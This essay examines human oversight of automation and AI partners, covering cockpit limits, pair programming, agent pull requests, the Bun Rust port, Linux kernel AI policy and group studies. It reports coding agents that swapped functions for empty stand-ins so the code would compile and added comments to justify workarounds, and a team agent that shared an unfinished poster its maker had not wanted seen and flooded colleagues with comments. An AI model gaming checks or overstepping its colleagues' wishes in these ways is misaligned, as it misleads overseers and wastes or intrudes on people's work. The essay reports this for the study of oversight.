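A limit that the pilot cannot override is useful in a sudden emergency. A pilot about to hit a mountain can pull the stick all the way back and let the computer find the steepest safe climb. But being able to override the limit is useful when the designers have not foreseen the emergency or the computer is wrong. In October 2008, false sensor data led the computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 to push the nose down twice over the Indian Ocean. The captain pulled back on the stick, at first without apparent effect,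 and more than 100 people were injured.

A firm limit is worth having if it prevents more harm by restraining pilots than it causes by acting on bad data. Accident reports alone cannot settle this, because they may leave out flights on which the limit prevented an accident. Whether or not the limit is firm, the crew needs to know that it exists and how to switch it off.

### An AI pilot in a three-member drone crew

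Most cockpit automation controls a narrow task and exchanges little information with the crew. Nancy Cooke, Mustafa Demir, Nathan McNeese and colleagues tested automation that works more like a colleague. In a simulator, three-member crews flew a drone to photograph a series of targets. A navigator planned the route, a pilot set the speed and altitude, and a photographer took the pictures. They communicated by text chat.

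The researchers compared 30 crews, ten of each kind:

- In the **synthetic** crews, an AI agent was the pilot. It ran on a computer model of human thinking, and its partners knew that it was not a person.
- In the **control** crews, the pilot was an ordinary participant.
- In the **experimenter** crews, the pilot was a trained member of the research team who asked for and supplied information at the right moments.

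Each crew flew five 40-minute missions. Photographing a target required a three-stage exchange. First, the navigator told the pilot about the next waypoint and its restrictions. The pilot and photographer then negotiated a suitable speed and altitude. Finally, the photographer confirmed a good picture so that the crew could move on. The pilot could ruin the photograph by leaving early or waste time by waiting too long.

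The experimenter crews had the highest mission scores. The synthetic crews scored about as well overall as the control crews but dealt with individual targets less efficiently. Judged by overall score, the AI agent therefore did about as well as a novice as pilot, but worse than a person who coordinated well. The experimenters also knew the task better than the participants, so coordination may not explain their whole advantage.

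Demir and colleagues counted how often crew members pushed information (sent it before anyone asked) and pulled it (asked for it). The synthetic crews did less of both than the all-human crews. Crews that pushed more information tended to perform better and have a better shared understanding of the situation. The AI pilot could answer requests but was poor at anticipating what its partners would need next. A further analysis found that the synthetic crews also coordinated more rigidly than the human crews.

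These results matter for oversight as well as efficiency, because a competent partner who shares little until asked can still leave others unaware of a developing problem. The others then have to know which question to ask, and on Flight 173 even a volunteered warning did not prevent the crash.

The three members also had different jobs, so the experiments tested how a crew coordinates, not how two parties resolve a disagreement over the same decision. The participants were not airline crews, and the agent is much older than current language models. A newer model would understand a wider range of messages, but it could converse fluently and still fail to send the crucial message in time.

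### Cooperation, collaboration and a missing second pilot

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes a similar distinction in its guidance on AI, published in 2024. Level 1 covers systems that assist a person, and Level 3 covers advanced automation that works with limited human supervision or none. Between them, Level 2 covers human-AI teaming, which EASA divides into two kinds:

- In **cooperation** (Level 2A), the AI system helps the person reach the person's own goal. It does tasks that the two have divided in advance and reports on them. The person keeps full authority.
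- In **collaboration** (Level 2B), they work towards a shared goal. They need a common understanding of the situation, and can discuss a problem and change who does what as it develops. The person has only partial authority over the system's actions.

A cooperating system resembles a capable subordinate, while a collaborating one is close to a peer. Collaboration is harder to reconcile with the principle that one pilot has final authority. If an AI system can take over part of a task during a flight, the crew must always know which decisions the system is making and how to take them back. The guidance describes what such a system would have to do, but it is not evidence that airliners already carry one.

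EASA has been more cautious about removing a human colleague. Manufacturers proposed that one pilot stay at the controls during the cruise phase of long-haul flights while the other slept. EASA commissioned research into whether this could be at least as safe as having two pilots on duty. The resulting report, quoted in AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025), found that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits.

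Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, describe a simulator session in which a lone pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The mistake went uncorrected until the resting pilot returned and the two worked through the decision together, using a standard list of facts, options, risks and benefits. Almost every pilot in these experiments worried about the loss of cross-checking.

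Software could check some predictable tasks, such as entering a valid altitude, but Rutten and colleagues conclude that current technology cannot check every task and decision. It also cannot match a fellow pilot at noticing that a colleague has become ill. A simulation study suggested that pilots take about 90 seconds on average to notice, and may pick up on sweating, closing eyes or illogical actions and then ask a question. Sensors are less reliable, and software that looks for strange commands may have none to analyse during a long cruise.

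The sleeping pilot is poorly placed to help in an emergency. Grogginess can impair judgement for up to 35 minutes after waking, and the pilot also needs a briefing on what has happened. Crews in the simulator found it hard to work as a team again after an interrupted rest. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot may have only 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, understand the danger and put on an oxygen mask.

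The research does not prove that flying with one pilot awake would cause more accidents. One of the simulator experiments had few participants, and manufacturers did not give the researchers details of all their planned systems. In one test, crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as without one, but the pilot who had been resting was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. The regulator has put the burden of proof on those who want to remove the second pilot, so missing evidence counts against the change.

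On 20 December 2025, Garmin Autoland, an automated landing system, made its first landing in a real emergency, near Denver, after a small twin-engined aircraft lost cabin pressure. It switched itself on, chose an airport, announced by radio that the pilot was incapacitated, and landed the aircraft. But the two pilots were conscious and had put on oxygen masks. According to the aircraft's operator, they could have taken control but chose to leave the system on and monitor it, because they faced cloud, ice and mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. The operator also said the system's all-or-nothing design influenced their choice. The pilots could let it fly the whole approach and landing or switch it off, but they could not share the work with it.

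## Software: pair programming trials and records of code review

Unlike the pilots who used Autoland, programmers can share work with an AI system in small pieces, accepting one line and rewriting the next, and they rarely have to decide within seconds. Software projects also record almost every change and who approved it. Researchers therefore have far more data on programming than on cockpits or clinics, but most of it covers what people approved, with very little on how carefully they checked it.

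### Two people at one computer

In pair programming, two programmers share a computer. The driver types, while the navigator reads each line as it appears, looks for mistakes and thinks about what should come next, much as the monitoring pilot in a cockpit watches the pilot who is flying. The two programmers swap roles often, so both know the code well enough to question it.

*The effectiveness of pair programming* (Hannay, Dybå and colleagues, 2009) combined 18 experiments that compared pairs with people working alone. In the table, a positive g means that pairs produced higher-quality work, took less time or needed less effort. The last column adds the unfavourable small studies that the researchers estimated were missing from the published record.

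| Outcome | Experiments | Average g | 95% confidence interval | g with estimated missing studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 14 | 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Time to finish | 11 | 0.54 | 0.13 to 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Total effort | 11 | −0.52 | −1.18 to 0.13 | −0.74 |

Pairs finished sooner than programmers working alone, but their advantage in quality was small and might disappear if unpublished studies were included. Pairs also tended to use more working time in total, because two people have to finish a job in half the time to use no more hours than one person.

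The averages hide large differences between programmers. The biggest experiment, by Arisholm and colleagues (2007), tested 295 professionals who changed existing programs. Hannay and colleagues report how its pairs compared with individuals of the same seniority:

| Programmers | Time | Total effort | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | +5% | +111% | +73% |
| Intermediate | −28% | +43% | +4% |
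| Senior | −9% | +83% | −8% |

Pairing helped juniors most on the more complex of two programs. Working alone, they got 34% of solutions right, and pairing raised this by 149%, to about 85%. Seniors working alone got 81% right, and pairing took them more effort without improving their accuracy. The individuals and the pairs took part at different times, so some of these differences may have other causes.

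Several studies attribute the benefits of pairing to the conversation rather than to the two roles. A junior programmer who has to explain an idea aloud may notice that it makes no sense. Hannay and colleagues also note that people often work less hard in groups, but that they can work just as hard, or even harder, when the task is absorbing or the group matters to them. The free-riding that economists predict is therefore not inevitable in human pairs.

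The extra effort of pairing may also replace work that a project would need anyway. In the only two experiments where pairing saved effort, the researchers compared teams of pairs with teams of individuals who also had to inspect the code. Getting a second reader takes much less human effort with an AI partner, but the person can lose the benefit of explaining and questioning if the AI system just supplies the code.

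### Questioning a colleague, accepting a suggestion

In *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots*, Welter, Schneider and colleagues (2025) tested this with 19 computer science students. They randomly assigned 12 to work in pairs and seven to work individually with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Everyone had 45 minutes to fill in missing functions in a password manager of about 400 lines. The pairs talked as they worked, and the Copilot users thought aloud.

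The researchers divided the recordings into episodes, each of which began when someone needed or offered a piece of knowledge. They then classified how each episode ended:

- **Assimilation.** The person understood the answer, and might restate it in their own words.
- **Trust.** The person accepted the answer without fully understanding it.
- **Gave up.** The person abandoned the question as too hard or frustrating.
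- **Lost sight.** Something else distracted the person or pair.
- **Unnecessary.** The person or pair decided that the knowledge didn't matter.

Human pairs averaged 35 episodes per session, while Copilot users averaged 18. Copilot users' episodes were more than twice as likely as the human pairs' to end in trust. In many of them, students accepted the code with little scrutiny and assumed it would work. One in eight of the human pairs' episodes ended in distraction, which almost never happened with Copilot.

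A larger share of the Copilot episodes counted as successful transfers of knowledge. But Welter and colleagues counted trust as success, so that share includes episodes in which the students did not understand the code. Copilot did teach them something useful about the database. Most students forgot the command that saves a change, and after Copilot suggested it in one function, they realised that the other functions needed it too.

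Students questioned Copilot less than they questioned each other, but this early version also gave them little chance to question it. It suggested code as they typed, and to ask it something they had to write an awkward comment in the program. Current agents can answer questions directly, which could lead people to ask more questions, or to accept more suggestions because the explanations are fluent.

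The experiment was also small. Its statistical tests treated the 336 episodes as separate observations, although they came from only 13 sessions, so one or two unusually trusting students could account for much of the difference. One person classified the episodes, and four others checked a sample. The study found less scrutiny but did not measure how often the trusted suggestions were wrong, so it does not show whether more scrutiny would have caught any errors.

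Welter and colleagues also summarise earlier comparisons. In Imai's study, people who wrote the game Minesweeper with Copilot added more lines than those with a human partner but had to delete more, which Imai took as a sign of lower quality. Kuttal and colleagues built a programming partner with a simulated face. People trusted it, and their productivity and code quality did not differ significantly from those of human pairs, but it struggled to explain its reasoning. Such a partner may still produce good code, but it gives the person much less help in judging that code.

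### Learning while an AI system writes

A navigator has to understand the code to review it, so the effect of AI on learning matters for oversight. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

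Those who used the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who worked without it. The largest gap was on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a navigator most needs. The AI users finished slightly sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant, so on average they learned less without a clear gain in speed.

People who asked the assistant to explain ideas learned more than those who had it write everything. But they chose how to use it, and people who ask for explanations may be better learners anyway. The quiz also came within minutes of the task, so it did not measure what people would remember months later.

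These results fit the pattern in human pairs, where juniors gained most from having to explain themselves. They also suggest a problem for employers. Junior programmers have the most to gain from a capable partner, but if the partner does the work for them, they may never learn enough to notice its mistakes. Senior programmers can review an agent's code using knowledge they acquired before agents existed, so a team may not notice that its juniors lack this knowledge until the seniors leave.

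### What pull requests record

On GitHub, a site where programmers share and develop code, a person or an AI agent proposes a change by opening a pull request. Others can comment, run tests and ask for revisions. A maintainer, who has authority over the project, then merges the change or closes the request without merging it. Because the maintainer makes the final decision, an agent that submits pull requests is closer to a subordinate than to a peer.

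The largest collection of these records is AIDev. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that it contains 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents, with 6,618 by people for comparison. Most researchers use a smaller set from popular projects. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports that this set contains 33,596 pull requests to 2,807 projects.

Maintainers turn down many of the agents' pull requests. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) began with 11,048 closed pull requests to well-known projects, 61% of which maintainers had merged. Bug fixes did worse in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), where maintainers closed 46% of 3,225 fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude without merging them.

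Such averages depend heavily on which agents are in the sample. The second study left out OpenAI's Codex because its authors could not identify what Codex had contributed to each fix. In *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), Codex produced 4,338 of 8,106 bug fixes and Claude Code only 115, so an overall average would mostly describe Codex. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found the highest acceptance rate for Claude, even though people mostly used it on larger and more complex projects. It also found that acceptance varied from quarter to quarter without a steady upward trend.

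The fairest comparison between agents and people uses the same programmers on the same projects. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), which summarises several such studies, reports that Watanabe and colleagues did this for Claude Code and found that maintainers merged its pull requests less often than the same programmers' own. Differences in programmers' reputations or projects' standards can't easily explain that gap, but programmers may give agents different tasks from the ones they do themselves.

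A request can be rejected without anyone finding a fault in it. In the same summary, Ehsani and colleagues classified rejected requests by hand and found that most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or the code failed to build or pass its tests. Hindi and colleagues found that the main problem among rejected requests with review comments was faults in what the code did. But most rejected requests had no comments on specific lines, so reviewers' written reasons describe only the cases where someone engaged with the code.

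Several studies found that larger changes were less likely to be merged. Large changes may contain more mistakes, or reviewers may not want to read them. Either way, a volunteer maintainer may not have time to review a thousand lines that an agent produces at once.

### What the records leave out

Of the 11,048 closed requests, 1,249 (about 11%) had no human comment. The researchers excluded these and called the rest "human-reviewed". But a comment may be a careful analysis or a single word of thanks, and a maintainer may study a change for an hour and merge it without commenting. The share of requests with comments is therefore a poor estimate of the share that someone read properly.

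Acceptance rates have a similar weakness. Suppose an agent submits 100 changes and 39 are faulty. A careful reviewer who rejects exactly those 39 and a careless one who rejects 39 at random both have an acceptance rate of 61%, but the careless reviewer merges about 24 faulty changes and the careful one merges none.

Time to merge is also a poor measure of attention. Researchers calculate it from when a request opens to when it closes, so a request that takes three days may have spent nearly all of that time in a queue. If a request closes in two minutes, it may have had no review, or the programmer who directed the agent may have read every line before opening it. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* notes that researchers can't use AIDev to tell whether an agent submitted a request independently or a person asked for it, so the most important human check may have happened before the record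 begins.

Records from inside a coding tool show more directly when users approve or interrupt an agent's work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks permission before it changes a file or runs a command, but users can let it proceed automatically. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users.

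One explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for problems, which could be better oversight than routine approval. However, users who persist with the tool may differ from those who try it briefly, so the figures do not show that experience changed anyone's habits. The figures also do not show how many mistakes users missed, so someone who stops the agent in 9% of turns might be catching nearly every serious error or only the obvious ones.

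Click logs can't settle whether reviewers paid attention, because attention leaves few traces, as the circuit-board experiment showed. A company could learn more by planting known faults in agents' pull requests, provided it removes any missed faults before release.

### A million lines in 11 days

Sometimes a programmer can't realistically read all the code. Bun is a widely used set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervised the work, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once. Anthropic owns Bun and makes Claude, so this is an insider's account of the company's own product.

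The original program had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, a person would need about 1,340 hours, or 33 working weeks, to read it. The finished change added 1,009,272 lines, which would take more than 2,500 hours. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, so each minute of output would have taken a person over three hours to read.

Sumner replaced most of the line-by-line human review with a series of checks:

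1. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude recorded the result in a guide. Other agents prepared and checked a second guide to how the program should manage memory. Sumner read both.
2. The agents translated three files as a trial before starting on all 1,448.
3. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults, and a fourth made corrections.
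4. The agents worked through about 16,000 errors that the Rust compiler, the software that turns source code into a working program, had reported.
5. They ran Bun's existing tests and corrected the code until every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.
6. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried the program by hand and merged the change.

The reviewing agents saw the proposed change without the writer's reasoning and were instructed to assume the code was wrong. This reduces the risk that the reviewers repeat the writer's judgment. In one case, a reviewing agent found that new code, which the compiler had accepted, released memory that another part of the program still needed. However, the writers and reviewers all ran on the same model, so they could still miss the same faults.

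Sumner focused mainly on the process. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, the agents replaced some troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, which compiled but didn't do the functions' work. Some agents also added long comments to justify doubtful workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and within hours the agents stopped both practices. Correcting one instruction fixed a fault that might otherwise have appeared in hundreds of places.

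Sumner also compared much of the old and new code side by side and checked whether the reviewers were catching real differences. This was a sample, and there is no published figure for how much of the code Sumner read. Oversight requires knowledge, time and power, and Sumner had the power and much of the knowledge but lacked the time. The checks made up for this by directing attention to the places most likely to need it.

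### Whether tests count as oversight

A test runs part of a program and compares the result with the right answer. On one version of Linux, Bun's suite ran 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million such comparisons. No person could make that many checks by reading. Tests also make the same comparisons every time, whereas a human reviewer can get tired or start to trust the agent after a week of good work.

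Tests are better understood as a tool for oversight than as a substitute for it, because someone must still choose what they check and refuse to merge code that fails. They help a person oversee more work if that person understands what they cover, the agent cannot weaken them, and a failure stops the work. Bun met these conditions unusually well. Its developers had built the suite to test the old program, the tests did not depend on the language Bun was written in, and Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any during the translation.

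A translation also has a clear standard, because the new program should behave like the old one, but a new feature has no old version to match. If an agent misunderstands what the customer wants and then writes both the feature and its tests, the code can pass every test and still be wrong, so a person has to check the tests against the purpose of the feature.

Even Bun's test suite missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, or things the translation broke, and says the team fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a check also updated the list of files that Bun reloads during development. Rust removes that kind of check from the released version of a program, so the released version of Bun stopped updating the list, although the developers' own version still worked.

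A tired person comparing the two versions line by line could easily have missed this too, because the lines looked almost identical. The 19 regressions therefore do not show that full human review would have been safer. The true number of faults could also be higher, since users may not have found them all yet. Sumner reports that the new version also fixes 128 bugs that remained in the last Zig version.

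The team merged the change without yet releasing it to everyone, then ran 11 rounds of AI security review and tested the parts of Bun that read files by continuously feeding them generated inputs. When this testing finds a bug, Claude proposes a fix and a person reviews it. Human review resumed at this stage because a person can properly read a fix of a few lines.

The Bun port is one successful project by the original program's creator, so it is weak evidence about what an ordinary team could do. Someone who knew Bun less well might not have noticed the empty stand-ins or known which parts to read. The case shows that supervising the process can work when good tests already exist and the supervisor could have written the code. New programmers who learn mainly by delegating to agents may not develop the skill to supervise this way.

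### Who may sign a Linux patch

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, handle accountability by deciding whose name can go on a proposed change, or patch. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to each patch to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence.

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding the Signed-off-by line, because only a person can legally make the certification. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, sign the patch and take full responsibility for it, even if an agent found the bug and wrote the entire fix.

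A companion document, the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, requires contributors to be able to explain and defend everything they submit. They should say which tools they used and which parts of the patch those tools produced. If most of the code came from a few prompts, they should include the prompts.

Maintainers can ask a contributor to explain a patch, require more testing, give the patch lower priority than work written by people, or refuse it. If the contributor can't defend the code, maintainers may reject it without a detailed review. An agent can write a patch faster than a maintainer can read one, so without such a rule, a contributor could save an hour by using AI and add several hours to the maintainer's work.

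By November 2026, the policy also had rules for how AI assistants handle bugs. For any nontrivial bug, an assistant must try to reproduce the problem, write a fix and confirm that the fix works. If it can't do any one of these, it must say so openly. It must never send anything itself, so a person has to decide whether the result is worth a maintainer's time. The stated reason is practical: maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes.

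Developers have found it harder to agree on how much to record about the AI system. The version of the policy released with Linux 7.0 in 2026 called for an "Assisted-by" line naming the agent and the model. In a message to other developers, Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for this. The project could find the patches a model had helped to write if a court ruled against that model on copyright, or if the model turned out to produce a particular kind of security flaw. Corbet was not sure that either use would ever be practical.

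A later version of the Linux kernel documentation shortened the line to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model). Reviewers can still see that AI was involved, but they can no longer use the line to find every patch from one faulty model. When another developer proposed dropping the requirement, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman objected that the line was already useful for many patches.

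These rules depend largely on honesty. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Sasha Levin, the developer who promised to write the policy down, did not commit to enforcing it. A contributor can hide the use of AI or sign a patch without reading it. The signature would still identify someone to blame, but blame alone may not make people check carefully. Telling doctors that they were fully responsible did not improve their diagnoses. The kernel is better protected by maintainers, who can ask a contributor difficult questions and refuse the patch if the answers are poor.

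### A disputed sign-off rule at Amazon

According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, the Financial Times obtained an internal Amazon briefing that linked a "trend of incidents" to changes made with generative AI. The newspaper reported that, after several failures of Amazon's shopping site, junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputes an important part of the story.

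Amazon said the claim about new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools was false. It said that none of the incidents it reviewed involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still said the cause was unrelated to AI, and blamed its own systems for letting a user error spread further than it should have. The Financial Times reported that an early version of the meeting document named AI-assisted changes as a factor, and that the reference was deleted before the meeting, according to Fortune (2026).

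NDTV, citing internal documents seen by Business Insider, reports that Amazon made a broader change, beginning a 90-day "code safety reset" for critical systems. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff that temporary practices would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail site. Both accounts could be true if the new rules covered all changes to those systems, whether made with or without AI. The public evidence supports a temporary tightening better than a permanent rule about AI.

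A rule that requires senior approval also has to allow time for review. If five engineers each submit 500 lines of code a day, a senior engineer reading 400 lines an hour would need more than six hours a day to review it all. With less time, the senior engineer would have to approve some of the code unread.

Amazon says that only one incident involved an AI tool, and that AI had written none of the code involved. By that account, closer review of AI-written code would not have prevented the incident. A second engineer could have helped by knowing the wiki was out of date or by asking where the advice came from. Limits on how far one person's mistake can spread would have helped even if neither engineer had noticed anything wrong.

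## Field studies of AI members in working groups

At Amazon, an engineer who knew that the wiki was out of date could have helped only by telling a colleague who listened. Similarly, when several people share one AI system, one person may notice its mistake while another is about to act on it, so oversight also depends on whether people still listen to each other.

Suppose two people work with an AI system and each notices a share p of its mistakes, independently of the other. They correct a mistake if both notice it, or if one notices it and convinces the other. If people accept a share u of their colleague's valid objections, the share of mistakes they correct is:

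p² + 2p(1 − p)u

If two people must agree before correcting an AI system, and each independently notices 60% of its mistakes, they correct 84% of mistakes when they always accept each other's objections, 74% when they accept 80% of them, and 60% when they accept half. One person who could correct the system alone would also correct 60%. The break-even point is one half whatever share of mistakes each person notices, so two people who must agree but dismiss more than half of each other's valid objections oversee the system less well than either would alone.

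### Students who responded less to each other

In July 2026, Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, posted *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*. It was a laboratory experiment, but it measured how people in a group respond to one another, which most field studies do not. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), small groups of undergraduates had about 18 minutes to decide, by text chat, whether to send rescuers to a climber stranded near a summit as a storm approached. Midway through, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings and had not registered a route.

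Seventeen groups had three students each. The other 16 had two students and an AI system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, instructed to act as a peer called "Clever Lamarr". The researchers analysed the chats with software that compares each message with the sender's earlier messages and with everyone else's.

| Measure | What it captures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | How much a member contributes | AI system first in all 16 groups |
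| Internal cohesion | How consistent members are with their own earlier messages | AI system first or joint first in 14 of 16 |
| Newness | How much fresh information a member adds | AI system lower than the students |
| Communication density | How much meaning each message carries | AI system lower than the students |
| Responsivity | How much a member picks up on teammates' messages | Students with AI 0.065, students without AI 0.098 |
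| Social impact | How much teammates pick up on a member's messages | Students with AI 0.068, students without AI 0.099 |

Students in the AI groups scored about a third lower on responsivity and social impact than students in the all-human groups, though their own messages were about as new and as dense. They also reported a weaker sense that everyone had equal influence. Their sense of belonging was lower too, at 4.58 against 5.27, but the difference was borderline significant after the researchers adjusted for multiple tests.

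Group size could explain some of this, because students in the AI groups had only one human partner to respond to, while those in all-human groups had two. Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, also points out that the AI groups included only three men and that the researchers tested a single small model with one fixed personality. They limited its messages to 50 tokens, or roughly 40 words, which may be one reason each message contained so little. Both accounts report 80 students, although full groups of these sizes would need 83.

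In groups where the AI system talked more, students felt less valued (r = −0.52). If each of the 16 groups counts once, the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to about −0.8. The researchers did not vary how much the system talked, so its talking may not have been the cause. They found no sign that the gap between the two kinds of group grew during the session, and concluded that the social harm was immediate. With only 33 groups, they could easily have missed a gradual change.

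The scores give a reason to doubt that u stays the same when an AI system joins a group, but they can't supply a value for u because they are not shares of messages. The experiment also did not measure checking. The rescue dilemma had no right answer, nobody planted an error in the AI system's messages, and most of the remarks that students failed to pick up were probably not objections.

Other experiments make the result more believable. In two randomised experiments reported in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024), exposure to AI changed people's shared language, their shared attention and how close they felt as a group. In *Coordinating Minds*, a randomised trial presented in April 2026, students in human-only teams reported learning more from each other and considering ideas more inclusively than students with an AI teammate. Choi, Samadi and colleagues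 (2025), who include several of the same Irvine researchers, found that a GPT-4 teammate often took the lead in group decisions.

People may not notice how an AI system influences their group, or may not value the system. In *Out of sync* (2026), student teams worked with an AI teammate for five weeks. They adapted their language to a supportive version of it but rated that version unhelpful. An employer who asks staff whether an agent is useful will therefore not learn how much it has changed how they talk to each other.

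The evidence from ordinary offices is weaker. *AI can weaken relationships between people* (Werdmuller, 2026) summarises a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 desk workers in 20 industries. Trust and coordination were at least 20% lower among those who turned to AI instead of a teammate. But people who already distrust their colleagues have more reason to ask an AI system, so the survey can't show whether the distrust or the AI use came first.

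### One person with AI in place of two

Companies may also use AI to do without the second person. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in *Organization Science* in June 2026, reports an experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. They spent a full working day developing solutions to real problems from their own business units, and the best proposals would go before the units' leaders. The researchers randomly assigned people to work in one of four ways:

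- alone without AI
- in a pair without AI
- alone with generative AI
- in a pair with generative AI

Each pair had one specialist from research and development and one from the commercial side. Several independent evaluators judged the proposals. People working alone with AI produced proposals about as good as those from pairs without AI. They also reported more positive emotions than people working alone without AI.

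AI also made the two professions' proposals more alike. Without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones, but both groups produced more balanced proposals when they used it.

These outcomes concern performance and feelings. The experiment came closest to studying checking when it analysed how well people chose among their ideas. AI improved the ideas but did little for the accuracy of the choice, so human judgement was still valuable at that stage. The experiment did not test whether people notice that an idea rests on a false figure, which is a different skill from choosing the most promising idea.

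A manager could reasonably conclude from the main result that individuals using AI can replace pairs. That change would affect oversight more than the quality scores indicate. A researcher working alone with AI can write a proposal with a convincing commercial half that nobody with commercial experience has read. In a pair, the commercial specialist would at least have had a chance to object.

### Directing the work instead of editing it

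In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) studied an AI system with more initiative. They recruited 2,234 people online and randomly assigned them to work with another person or with an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The partners shared a workspace, where the agent could send messages, write and edit text, and choose or generate images. It could do everything a human partner could except submit an ad, so the person kept formal authority.

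| Measure | Teams with an AI agent, compared with human teams |
|---|---|
| Ads per worker | 50% more |
| Messages sent per person | 56% more |
| Direct edits to the text | 73% fewer |
| Work delegated to the partner | 17% more |
| Quality of text | Higher |
| Quality of images | Lower |
| Variety among the ads | Lower |

Ju and Aral then ran the ads on the social network X, where they appeared almost five million times. Ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally well overall. This field test covered only the ads, and the teamwork took place among paid online participants who had no continuing job or colleagues to consider.

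The increase in output also left less human attention for each ad. If "worker" means a person and everyone had the same amount of time, people with an AI partner spent a third less human time on each ad. A team of two people would still have produced more ads in total than one person with an AI partner, because it had twice as many workers.

The fall in direct edits could mean that people accepted the agent's text without reading it closely, or that they found faults and told the agent to fix them. They did send more messages, and a larger share of those messages concerned the content of the ads or how to carry out the work. The number of edits, like the number of comments on a pull request, is therefore a poor measure of checking.

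People who delegated more produced better text, but their ads were more alike. If an agent misunderstands the report, the same mistake may then appear in many ads. Neither this experiment nor the one at Procter & Gamble counted factual errors, and an ad that exaggerates the report might even attract more clicks. They also did not measure what the AI could do alone, so they can't show whether people and AI did better together than the AI would have by itself.

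Ju and Aral found that participants who kept to the task produced better ads with an AI partner, while friendlier conversation went with higher productivity in human teams. But the researchers randomised only the partner and let people choose how to talk, so these results may reflect more capable participants talking differently.

### An agent with its own account

In *The Cybernetic Teammate* and in Ju and Aral's experiment, people worked with AI on a task the researchers had set. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, published in September 2026, describes Team Agent, an agent that stayed in people's normal team chats for weeks or months. More than 20 teams at a large technology company used it over five months. The researchers, who work for the same company as the agent's developers, interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams but did not observe the teams at work.

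Team Agent had its own account, and a team could give it the same access to chats, documents and code as a human colleague. It answered requests, but it could also act without one. For example, it could:

- file a bug report after a discussion in the chat
- schedule a meeting that seemed necessary
- turn a brainstorming session into a document
- warn a team that its work was departing from an earlier decision
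- send someone a private message, if the team's settings allowed it

Some of the agent's contributions were useful. One participant said it had found a fault in a way no human would have tried. Another appreciated a private message pointing out that their work had drifted from the team's plan, the kind of unprompted objection a good peer makes.

The agent also broke rules that nobody had written down. It treated differences between versions of a document as contradictions and left so many comments that several developers lost part of a morning to them. It tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. When someone said that a poster was going well, the agent posted a link to the unfinished version, which it had permission to open but which the poster's maker had not wanted anyone to see.

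The agent's mistakes about disagreement matter more for oversight. When people in a chat raised different points of view, the agent took this for a conflict and offered to arrange a meeting to resolve it. It also privately criticised the tone of a sarcastic joke. One participant felt a "need to be super positive all the time" to avoid its complaints, and another suspected that the team had begun to use the chat less. Some people moved sensitive conversations to chats without the agent, where they could speak more freely but colleagues outside those chats would not hear any objections they raised.

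One participant described a "bystander effect" when people asked for help. The agent replied without helping, but colleagues assumed that someone was dealing with the problem, so nobody else answered. This is diffusion of responsibility among the humans, and the agent's reply in the chat was enough to cause it, even without persuasion or formal authority.

### Nine people and one intern

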